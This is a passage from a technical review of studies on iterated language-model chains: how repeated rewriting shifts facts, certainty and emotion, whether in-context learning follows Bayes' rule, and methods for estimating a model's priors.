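A model's first answer can be a poor guide to its later ones. With one seed, Mistral 7B's first text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Some of Mistral's continuation chains also degenerated. In one, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and later texts contained little else. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis.

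They also alternated Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B in the same chain. The attractor of the mixed chain was often, but not always, between the attractors of the two models run alone. Similarly, a mixed chain of Bayesian learners does not necessarily settle on an average of their priors.

### Attractors before and after post-training

Perez and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B to see what post-training contributes. The post-trained models had a lower attractor for length and a higher one for difficulty, so their chains led towards shorter and harder texts. Post-training also appeared to strengthen attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty.

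The positions for toxicity and positivity hardly moved. Perez and colleagues suggest that the base models were already close to what people want, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training text. They also propose that post-training strengthens an attractor when people share the same preferences, as they do about toxicity, and weakens it when their preferences vary.

This is a conjecture, since it rests on only two pairs of models and four properties. In any chain with an instruction, a base model may also treat the request to rephrase as the start of a document and write something else. Part of the difference in length or difficulty could then come from a failure to do the task. Solved examples in the prompt would help a base model do the task, but they would also influence the style of its answers.

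Even so, the shifts suggest that a chatbot's chain reflects more than its original training text. The bias towards stereotypes that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found may come from that text, but they didn't test a base model, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had increased or reduced it.

### Which facts survive a hundred steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text, at a temperature of 1.

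In the first of five studies, the seed was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it, such as names, sums, dates, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average, 8.8 details remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps, so Gemini took longer to reach a stable version than ChatGPT had.

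The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also lasted well. Dates survived in 35 per cent of cases and the result of the council's vote in 30 per cent. Quotations, percentages, claims and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared, often within one to three steps.

The final texts had only about 50 words, which accounts for the amount of information lost. Randomly cutting the 195-word article to 50 words would leave about 6.7 of its 26 details, and Gemini kept somewhat more. Its preferences show in which details it kept, though a request for the important parts of a news story is itself a good reason to keep the place and the cost.

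Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the loss of expressions of doubt makes the remaining claims sound more certain. For example, an article might report that a councillor thought the budget was "likely to increase", and a later version might state the increase as a fact. Their count can't confirm this, because it records only whether an expression is still there. The expression also disappears if the whole sentence about the budget is cut, and in that case no claim has become more certain.

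### Certainty

The second study measured certainty directly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hesitant ("might be considered by some") to extremely confident ("mathematical fact"). On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the hesitant texts had become more assertive and the confident ones less so, with all ten averages close to 4.4.

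The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.81 to 0.60 points, about an eighth of its original size. On Perez and colleagues' measure, this would be an attractor strength of roughly 0.88. The texts that started out more assertive still scored slightly higher at the end (4.54 compared with 4.29).

The most confident texts moved further than the most hesitant ones, and Ghafouri and Ferrara infer from this that Gemini penalises overconfidence more than hesitation. However, the most confident text started 2.8 points from the final value and the most hesitant only 2.0, so an equal pull from both sides would also have moved the confident texts further.

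The attractor at 4.4 has two possible explanations. A model that passes on only the important parts may delete both "perhaps" and "undeniably", and a plain sentence without either may score about 4.4. Alternatively, Gemini may have learned that the evidence on sweeteners is mixed and may adjust the text to match. Testing one topic can't show which is right. The same chains could be run on texts about a well-established fact, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and on texts about a claim with almost no support. The final values for the two would differ only if Gemini were adjusting the text to match what it had learned about the subject.

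Repeated rewriting does not always reduce confidence and hesitation equally. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied how models distort certainty when they apply the same rewriting task repeatedly. Distortion towards lower certainty stayed nearly flat along the chain, below 15 per cent for four of the five models. The paper describes a mixture of stabilisation and changes that compound in one direction. This need not conflict with the result for Gemini. Few ordinary texts are as overconfident as Ghafouri and Ferrara's most extreme ones, so there may be little certainty to remove.

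*From 'May' to 'Is'* also reports that distortion was 9 to 20 per cent higher when the models always chose the most probable word. Random sampling therefore does not explain the changes in certainty.

### Viewpoints, political arguments and emotions

In the third study, the seed presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data: that wide access is useful, that it is risky, and that trust matters most. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100 to 59 per cent. Gemini increasingly turned statements such as "one perspective emphasizes" into frameworks, principles and numbered lists, but the texts still largely avoided taking a position on the issue.

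The method may exaggerate the loss of viewpoints. It counted a view as present only if the text contained at least two keywords for it, so a view that Gemini had restated in other words would count as missing. Still, when another language model rated how far the texts presented a framework rather than people's opinions, on a scale from 1 to 5, the score rose from 1.33 to 3.29 by the final texts.

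The fourth study compared political arguments. One text was about apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other was about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text gave one strong and one weak argument for each side. Ghafouri and Ferrara chose the strong arguments based on earlier research on what people find persuasive, and had a language model check the choice.

After 100 steps, the texts contained 25 per cent of the key terms of the strong arguments and 14 per cent of those of the weak ones. Key terms from arguments for and against survived at almost equal rates, 19 and 20 per cent. Gemini thus showed no consistent political preference on these two issues, at least in what it passed on. A count of key terms would miss any political bias in how the arguments were worded.

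When each argument went through a chain alone, the advantage of the strong ones was small for housing and absent for the speaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition mainly harms weak arguments. The environmental argument for housing, for example, kept 34 per cent of its key terms when alone and 14 per cent in competition. But across all eight arguments, the difference in losses between strong and weak ones was not statistically significant. The order of the arguments could also explain the strong ones' advantage in competition, because both texts gave the strong argument before the weak one on each side and Gemini may have kept more of whichever came first.

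The fifth study began with posts about a career change at five levels of emotional intensity. After 100 steps, all five were less emotional on a scale from 1 to 7, but they did not converge on one value. The strongest post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the middle one from 4.02 to 3.17, while the second-strongest fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below posts that started out much calmer. No straight line with a positive slope could relate starting to final intensity and produce this reversal, so the wording of each post must have mattered as well as its intensity.

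### What human readers noticed

For each of these five subjects, about 200 people read either original texts or versions that had passed through the chain and then been rewritten a last time for a human reader. Those who read the original library article answered more than 80 per cent of the factual questions correctly, while those who read the later version answered 42 per cent correctly. Support for the renovation did not differ significantly between the two groups.

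Readers found later versions of the sweetener texts more credible. On a scale from 1 to 7, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hesitant text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a confident one. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that people may trust such texts because the model has removed signs of doubt. But the originals in this experiment were deliberately exaggerated, and many readers would reasonably find a moderate version more credible. Starting with texts that express an appropriate level of certainty would be a fairer test.

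The chains also made a balanced text about a university speaker seem more one-sided. Readers' agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, although their average support for the invitation stayed about the same. Ratings of how genuine emotional posts seemed fell from 5.25 to 3.72 for a calm post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for an intense one. Readers can therefore notice some of the changes without knowing the original, so those changes are less likely to be just artefacts of keyword counts and automated judges.

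### Wording that keeps changing

A text can keep changing after its length or tone has settled. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase single sentences or translate them into another language and back. When the models always chose the most probable word, most chains soon began to repeat themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

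At a temperature of 0.7, the chains kept producing new sentences. When Geng and colleagues continued some of them through GPT-4o mini for 500 steps, about two thirds to three quarters still produced at least one sentence in the last 50 steps that had not appeared before. The researchers also estimated each chain's stationary distribution from its first half and tested the estimate against the second half. It did no better than assuming that each sentence would be as frequent as in the first half, and they concluded that the chains had not settled.

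Unsettled wording may not matter to a researcher measuring tone, since many different sentences have the same tone. But when a chain is run at a temperature of zero, a repeated sentence does not necessarily reflect the model's expectation. The two sentences about a prologue are so close to the seed that they mainly show how little the model changed it.

### How far the instruction produces the result

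Ghafouri and Ferrara tested the instruction's effect most directly in their work on emotions. They wrote five more posts about the career change, each with one dominant emotion, and ran 100 chains from each. They then gave Gemini the final text with a new instruction to share it with a human reader. A language model judged which of the five emotions best described each text.

| Emotion of the original post | Texts with the same emotion after 100 steps | After one more step, for a human reader |
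|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The anxiety in the posts remained almost unchanged after 100 steps between AI agents, but a single step for a human reader removed it from most of them. More than half of the anxious posts then expressed hope, although the new instruction did not ask for this. The end of the chain had therefore measured what Gemini passes on to another AI agent, and Gemini treats the same text differently when the audience changes.

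The near-disappearance of disgust is harder to interpret. After 100 steps, the judge classified 61 per cent of these texts as hopeful, but it had to choose one of the five emotions. A bland announcement of a new job and a move to Seattle may look more like hope than like the other four.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) varied the instruction more systematically, using programs instead of ordinary prose. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repeatedly modify small programs that steer an agent around a grid, with 50 different instructions, three starting programs and 300 steps per chain. They also ran chains in which an ordinary algorithm replaced random parts of the program, to see whether such a simple programming language left room for variety.

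The random chains visited about 143 different program structures on average, while 87 per cent of Gemini's chains visited fewer than 20. The same programs were possible in both kinds of chain, so a small number of possible programs can't explain the difference. Some of Gemini's chains ended up alternating between two programs, like the sentences about a prologue.

But the result depended heavily on the instruction. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", Gemini produced an average of 140 structures, almost as many as the random algorithm. When they asked for "a small mutation", it produced an average of 1.7. Instructions with similar meanings could also produce very different results. Results varied between models too. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with a single structure in at least one chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225.

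Perez and colleagues found that their attractors were stable when they reworded each instruction in five ways, and Geng and colleagues saw only small differences between two prompts for rephrasing. Those versions were requests for nearly the same thing, whereas many of Gurkan and colleagues' instructions differed in the amount of change requested. Testing a few rewordings of one request therefore cannot show that a result would hold for a different request.

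The evidence from story chains so far only partly separates the effects of the instruction from those of the model's priors. An instruction to shorten explains why details disappear, but not why stereotypical details survive slightly better than others. An instruction to pass on what is important also influences which details survive, because the model has to rank them. If a threat, a sum of money or a strong argument then survives, this shows what the model treats as important for the reader, and it may treat a danger as important while considering it very unlikely. Changes in certainty are the most ambiguous, since "perhaps" and "undeniably" are both easy to leave out of a shorter text.

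A control like Gurkan and colleagues' random algorithm would help too. A program could delete random phrases from the sweetener texts until they were as short as Gemini's versions, and the same judge could rate their assertiveness. If the shortened texts also scored about 4.4, shortening would be enough to explain the convergence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* proposes comparing human chains told to preserve only the meaning with chains told to preserve both the meaning and the certainty. Researchers could do the same with models. If Gemini still moved hesitant and overconfident texts towards the same tone after being told to preserve their certainty, the request for the important parts could not be the cause.

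## Do language models meet the conditions of the proof?

In a retelling chain, the instruction may produce much of the result. Numerical chains mostly avoid this problem, but their final answers match the model's prior only if the model meets the conditions of the proof. It has to update by Bayes' rule, draw its answers from the posterior, assume that the data are generated the way the program generates them, and see only the data from the previous round. A model with fixed weights is the same learner in every round, although its expectations may still change with the wording of the prompt.

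### Why predicting text could lead to Bayes' rule

Zhu and Griffiths based their assumption of Bayesian updating partly on a mathematical result from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Xie and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-3 can read that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, and then complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", even though nobody had trained it to learn from examples in this way.

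They imagined training text in which every document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The concept comes from a prior, and a random process that depends on the concept then produces the words. A model that has learned the distribution of such documents perfectly will continue a text with the probabilities

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | concept, text) P(concept | text),

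where the sum runs over all concepts. The last factor is the posterior probability of the concept. Predicting such text accurately therefore requires Bayesian inference, even if developers train the model only to predict.

A prompt made of separate examples differs from the training documents. A biography, for instance, does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most probable answer still approaches the best possible one as the examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt, though the order of the examples affected how well they did.

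The theorem gives chains only limited support. It concerns the most probable answer after many examples, when the data outweigh the prior, whereas a chain relies on the whole distribution of answers after very little data. It also assumes a perfect model of the training text, and developers deliberately move a chatbot away from that text in post-training. Even a perfect model of human writing could give answers that vary too little. If people who predict a lifespan usually write down their best guess, the model will reproduce the spread of people's best guesses, which is narrower than the spread of lifespans.

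### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real models for a property that every Bayesian learner has, whatever its prior, when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen 7 heads in 10 flips. By Bayes' rule, it gives the next flip an 8 in 12 chance of heads, or two thirds. The learner now invents an eleventh flip with this probability, adds it to the record and predicts the twelfth. After an invented head the prediction rises to 9/13, and after an invented tail it falls to 8/13. The average is

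2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

the same as before. An invented flip contains no new evidence, so it should not change the prediction on average. This is the martingale property. For observations *z*₁ to *z*ₙ and any number of steps *k*, it requires that

P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ).

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's average prediction for patient 100 differs from its prediction for patient 51, the company's conclusion depends on the order in which the model fills in the missing results.

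The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a set of observations, had it generate more, and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian learner.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
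| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they also point out that small errors accumulate over long sequences. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of going wrong at least once within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. In a chain of prompts, the model starts afresh after each answer, so the results from short sequences are more relevant. The failures with symptoms and diagnoses are more worrying, because chains also present their data in words.

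### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt began with five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is largely temporary.

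The model may settle on a different belief from the one it started with, though. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78 per cent right when asked directly, but only 50 per cent when the researchers used its repeated answers. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. A model that reads its own output can settle on a stable answer for reasons unrelated to its original expectations. Kim and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

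*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports that as models read a series of coin flips, their predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and it attributes most of the errors to poor priors. To match the predictions closely, however, the researchers had to give older flips less weight. With each new flip, their formula multiplies the weight of the prior and of all earlier flips by a factor γ, which is 1 for a learner who assumes that the coin never changes. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the post-trained version.

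With these values, ten flips would reduce the prior to 28 per cent of its original weight in the base model and to less than 0.1 per cent in the post-trained one, whose predictions would depend mostly on the last two flips. A chain that listed ten flips in order would reveal very little about the post-trained model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 only the number of heads. Discounting old flips can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The simulated coin changed from 75 to 25 per cent heads halfway through, and a Bayesian learner who thinks that a coin's bias can change would also rely more on recent flips.

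The order of the data matters in other tasks too. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that with more worked examples in the prompt, shuffling them affected accuracy less in classification tasks but more in reasoning tasks. An experimenter can average out such effects by shuffling the data in every round. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) similarly claims in its title that models follow Bayes' rule on average but not in each case.

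Larger models do better by some measures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models and found that actual updates correlated more strongly with correct updates in larger and more capable models. But the correlation would be perfect even for a model that always updated half as much as it should. *BayesBench* (2026) examined the estimates themselves over 100 coin flips. Small models often stayed too close to an even split, while larger ones frequently became too confident.

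Reasoning before answering also helps. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models received hypotheses, prior probabilities and evidence, and returned a posterior. On one task, reasoning brought all three models tested much closer to Bayes' rule, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. This shows that a model can apply the rule to a prior given in the prompt, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 applied the rule to its own expectations when Zhu and Griffiths told it to reply with only a number.

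The same paper reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a conversation, but probabilities from separate conversations often conflicted. For instance, the probabilities of all the alternatives might not add up to one. Each round of a prompt chain is a separate conversation, so this inconsistency affects chains directly.

### Answers narrower than a posterior

A model could compute the posterior correctly and still fail to sample its answers from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of them. When they asked it to choose A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, it chose A every time. But when they asked it to describe such distributions, its descriptions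 were almost exactly right.

Post-training makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues gave base and post-trained models five target distributions and measured what share of their answers would have to change to match each one.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 54% |

OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, had an error of 24 per cent as a base model. The error rose to 32 per cent after training on example replies, 41 per cent after training on preferences between replies, and 44 per cent after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error in Qwen2.5.

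Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For some targets, GPT-4o's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, the second answer would still appear only about once in 1,100 draws. A 70 to 30 split between the two answers would require a temperature of about 17.

These experiments test whether a model can follow a distribution stated in the prompt, whereas a chain depends on how the model expresses its own uncertainty. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment comes closer to testing this. GPT-4o answered opinion questions as people described by their race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 57 per cent of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Real people who fit the same description hold different opinions, so draws from a posterior should have varied more.

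If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as GPT-4o mini seemed to do in Cui and Yu's coin chains, the answers in a chain vary only because the program's data are random. The spread of the final answers then depends heavily on how much data the program supplies per round.

Using a base model reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a base model covered the range of one target distribution much better than its post-trained version, but both failed to reproduce a U-shaped distribution. The order of the options can also influence what a model picks. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to choose at random among "left, right, up, down, fire" seemed to prefer "up", but tended to pick "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" were listed first.

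Refusals also distort the result. Zhu and Griffiths note that models typically avoid predicting elections, market prices, legal outcomes and disasters. Suppose the learner in the coffee example refuses to reply half the times it would have said "rare", and the program repeats the question until it gets an answer. This halves the weight of "rare" in every round. The chain then settles on "common" with a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent, instead of 80. Because the chain still converges normally, an experimenter can't detect the refusals from the final answers, and should therefore record how often the model refuses and in response to which data.

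### The data process that the model assumes

The proof also requires the learner to interpret the data according to the process that produced them. Zhu and Griffiths chose a process they considered reasonable for each question, but their prompts did not explain the processes to GPT-4. The result of the lifespan chain depends heavily on this choice.

Drawing ages evenly up to the predicted lifespan matches a learner who imagines meeting a man at a random point in his life. But the prompt asks about "a random T-year-old man", with a number in place of T. A natural way to answer is to estimate how long men who reach that age live. A man who will die at 60 and a man who will die at 100 are both certain to reach 40, so when T is 40, this learner rules out lifespans below 40 and keeps the relative proportions of the rest unchanged.

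If GPT-4 answers in this second way, the chain settles on a distribution in which each lifespan's share is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its length. In the example with lifespans of 60, 80 and 100 years, the final shares would be 24, 63 and 13 per cent, compared with 30, 60 and 10 per cent in the learner's prior. For Griffiths and Tenenbaum's bell curve of lifespans, the average would rise by about 3.4 years. The effect is larger for quantities that vary more relative to their average, such as film takings.

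More rounds could not reveal which process the model had assumed, because a suitable prior under either assumption leads to exactly the same answers. The experimenter could describe in the prompt how the program chose the age, but this may not work with base models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, base models largely ignored statements such as how often a coin lands on heads, and post-trained models used them somewhat better.

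### What each round remembers

A chain of separate prompts easily meets the condition that each learner sees only the latest data, but many other loops do not. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, compared three kinds of loop, mainly with GPT-4o mini. One added each output to a growing text, one replaced the old text with the new output, and one continued a dialogue. Kaplanski inserted extra text during the 30 steps and grouped the outputs by similarity to see whether the insertion changed where a loop ended up.

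In the loops with growing text, the effect of an insertion depended on how much of the earlier text stayed in the model's input. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) moved about 36 per cent of runs out of their original group, and they stayed out until the end. When the loop kept the whole history, this happened in about half of the runs, and in 75 to 80 per cent when the insertion was 1,500 tokens long. In the replacement loops, the insertion normally became the entire next text, so nearly every run changed group. Only 12 to 32 per cent changed group when the insertion was in the model's input for one step but the loop did not store it.

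Two runs of the growing-text loop without any insertion ended in different groups about 35 per cent of the time. The loops could still have settled, because two coffee chains that have both settled on a prior of 80 and 20 per cent will give different answers 32 per cent of the time.

Kaplanski measured the content of free text rather than beliefs, but memory matters just as much for a perfect Bayesian learner. Suppose the coffee chain starts with a "no" and the learner sees every resident's answer so far, instead of only the latest. After the first "no", the probability of "common" is 63 per cent. All later data come from the learner's own answers, so by the martingale property the average probability across such chains stays at 63 per cent. For chains that start with a "yes", it stays at 90 per cent, so the effect of the seed never fades. Within each chain, the learner becomes more and more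 certain of one hypothesis. The chain recovers the prior of 80 per cent only if the learner forgets the earlier rounds.

Visible earlier answers can also make a model look like a better sampler than it is. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models appeared able to sample several numbers in one reply because they conditioned each number on the earlier ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that the random sequences post-trained models produce most often contain no repetition, unlike real random draws. Asking for 100 lifespans in one conversation might therefore produce a plausible spread that reflects the model's idea of a varied list.

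### Whose prior is it?

Even a chain that met all the conditions would not show whether the expectations it recovered came from the model's original training text, from the assistant character that developers trained it to play, or from the role in the prompt. In the coin chains, for example, Zhu and Griffiths cast GPT-4 as a participant in a psychology experiment. If a model played a pessimistic doctor well, the chain would recover the doctor's prior, even if the model's answers outside that role reflected different expectations.

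An instruction can also change how strongly the prior affects an answer. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy, 2025) studied tasks with one correct answer, such as counting, in which models often give a more common sequence of words instead. Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge greatly improved its answers. A chain with that instruction would presumably end somewhere different from a chain without it, even with the same weights.

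An experimenter can separate the three sources by running the same chain through the base and post-trained versions of a model, and through the post-trained version in several roles. A result that stays the same in every role probably comes from the model or its assistant character. If the base model also produces it, post-training did not create it. A difference between the two versions is harder to interpret, because post-training changes how a model samples as well as its prior.

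A model's answers may also differ from what its internal activity represents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the two in games where models had to infer hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. A chain passes on only the answers, so it may measure the less coherent beliefs.

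Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested whether the prior a model gives when asked is the one it uses. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a best guess and a standard deviation for the weight of each patient characteristic in a simple formula for predicting a disease. They then had it predict the outcomes of randomly generated patients as if it were using such a formula, without showing it any real cases. They used these predictions to work out the weights it had applied. They repeated both steps with 100 versions of the instructions.

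The stated and used priors differed for all five diseases. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum), the distance between them was 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for the progression of diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The weights in the used priors were often close to zero, as if the characteristics made little difference. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 encoded the relevant information but could not use it when making predictions. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o can describe distributions that it cannot sample from.

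Capstick and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 25 real cases and checked whether its weights changed as Bayes' rule requires. They could make a reliable comparison for only two of the diseases. The new weights agreed with Bayes' rule for diabetes but not for heart disease.

The weights near zero may partly reflect poor arithmetic, since the model had to combine several numbers into one prediction without showing its work. Predicting a lifespan from an age is much easier, so the gap between stated and used priors may be smaller there. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to check a chain against a model's description of its expectations. If the two disagree, the chain may be wrong, or the model may not use the expectations it describes.

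### When an approximation is good enough

No model has to follow Bayes' rule exactly for a chain to be useful. Suppose that, for any data, at most a share ε of the model's answers would have to change to match the correct posterior. If λ is the fraction of the distance to the final distribution that remains after each round, the chain's final distribution differs from the prior by at most

ε / (1 − λ).

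In the coffee example with one resident per round, λ is 0.109, so an error of 5 per cent in each answer moves the result by at most 5.6 percentage points. With ten residents, λ is 0.687 and the limit rises to 16 points. Small errors therefore have little effect if each round contains little data. But post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an average error of 34 per cent in Jang and colleagues' test. With an error that large, the limit is 38 points even with one resident, so a result of 80 per cent would be compatible with a prior as low as 42 per cent.

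This supports the view that approximately Bayesian behaviour is enough, but only for models and questions with small errors. The prior that Zhu and Griffiths recovered for preventive causes also correlated better with GPT-4's other judgments than the alternatives did, which would be surprising if the prior reflected only the chain's procedure. Comparisons between two prompts may still be valid with larger errors if the errors are similar for both.

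The more cautious view is that a researcher should call the end of a chain only an attractor. Perez and colleagues took this position on their rewriting chains, and the evidence on sampling supports it for many numerical chains as well. Choi and colleagues argued that conflicting answers also produce a stationary distribution, and their argument applies here because of the inconsistencies between conversations.

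The cautious view is the better starting point. Anyone who calls the distribution at the end of a chain a prior is also claiming that, combined with Bayes' rule, it predicts how the model will answer when it sees other data. Researchers can test that claim for lifespans or causes by asking the model new questions outside the chain.

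## Measuring a model's priors without a chain

To measure GPT-4's prior for a subject such as lifespans, Zhu and Griffiths sent it 1,200 prompts and kept only the last 100 answers. An experimenter could instead read the model's answer probabilities, ask one question many times, or adapt a psychological test designed for people. These methods all take less computation than a chain, so a chain is worth running only if it measures something they don't.

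### Reading a prior from answer probabilities

Cheng and colleagues estimate a prior from the probability that a language model gives to each possible answer. They start from Bayes' rule in terms of odds. In the coffee example, the prior odds of "common" to "rare" are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. A yes is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as probable if the habit is common as if it is rare. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 9.33, which correspond to the probability of 90.3 per cent found earlier. Taking natural logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, 1.386 + 0.847, or about 2.23.

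With *K* possible answers, the method compares each one with the last. If θ is the prior, its log-ratios are *u*ₖ = log(θₖ/θ_K). The experimenter does the same with the answer probabilities that the model gives after prompt *i*, and calls the result *y*ᵢ. The method then assumes that

*y*ᵢ = *u* + *δ*ᵢ + noise,

where *δ*ᵢ is the evidence in the prompt, again as log-ratios. The evidence may differ from prompt to prompt, but *u* stays the same.

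Cheng and colleagues find the best *u* with the step-by-step optimisation that developers use to train neural networks. For this model, ordinary calculus gives the same answer in one line:

*u* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *δ*ᵢ) / (*m* + τσ²).

Here *m* is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ is the strength of a starting assumption that all answers are equally likely. If the prompts carry no evidence, *δ*ᵢ is zero and the estimate is the average log-ratio multiplied by *m* / (*m* + τσ²). With 200 prompts and τ = σ² = 1, that factor is 200/201, so the estimate is almost equal to the average log-ratio.

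Averaging log-ratios, rather than probabilities, lets an experimenter who balances the evidence across prompts recover a Bayesian learner's prior without knowing how strong the evidence is. In the coffee example, the prior probability of "common" is 80 per cent, and the posterior is 90.3 per cent after a yes and 63.2 per cent after a no. These probabilities average 76.7 per cent. The corresponding log-ratios are 2.23 and 0.54, and their average corresponds to exactly 80 per cent because the yes and the no are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

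When the evidence is unbalanced, the experimenter has to know what it is. Cheng and colleagues tested this case on artificial answers generated from a known prior over 26 options, with added evidence for option 12 or 18. Their method recovered the prior, while a plain average of the answers did not. But only their method used the evidence as an input, so the test mainly confirms that subtracting known evidence works.

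### Ciphers without a message

The first test on real models used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Cheng and colleagues generated 200 random strings of letters, told the models that each was an encrypted text, and asked for the shift, from 0 to 25. The strings contained no message, so no shift was a better answer than any other. The models were the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

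All three models favoured some shifts over others. Both Gemma models put most of their probability on a few shifts, mostly low ones, and the larger one strongly favoured a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama's probabilities were more spread out, with more weight on high shifts.

Some shifts will make a given random string look slightly more like English than others do. This effect favours no particular shift over many random strings, so averaging the log-ratios removes it. A general preference for certain numbers is harder to rule out. GPT-4o answers 42 most of the time when asked for a random number up to 100, and a model might similarly favour 3 whatever the question. To see how much of the pattern is specific to ciphers, one could ask the same three models for a random number from 0 to 25 and subtract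 those log-ratios from the ones for the cipher.

### Three answers to an ambiguous question

Cheng and colleagues then used the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 to measure social bias in question answering. The text in its ambiguous questions gives too little information to answer them. One example is about which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The model can choose the answer that fits the stereotype, the answer that goes against it, or "unknown", which is correct.

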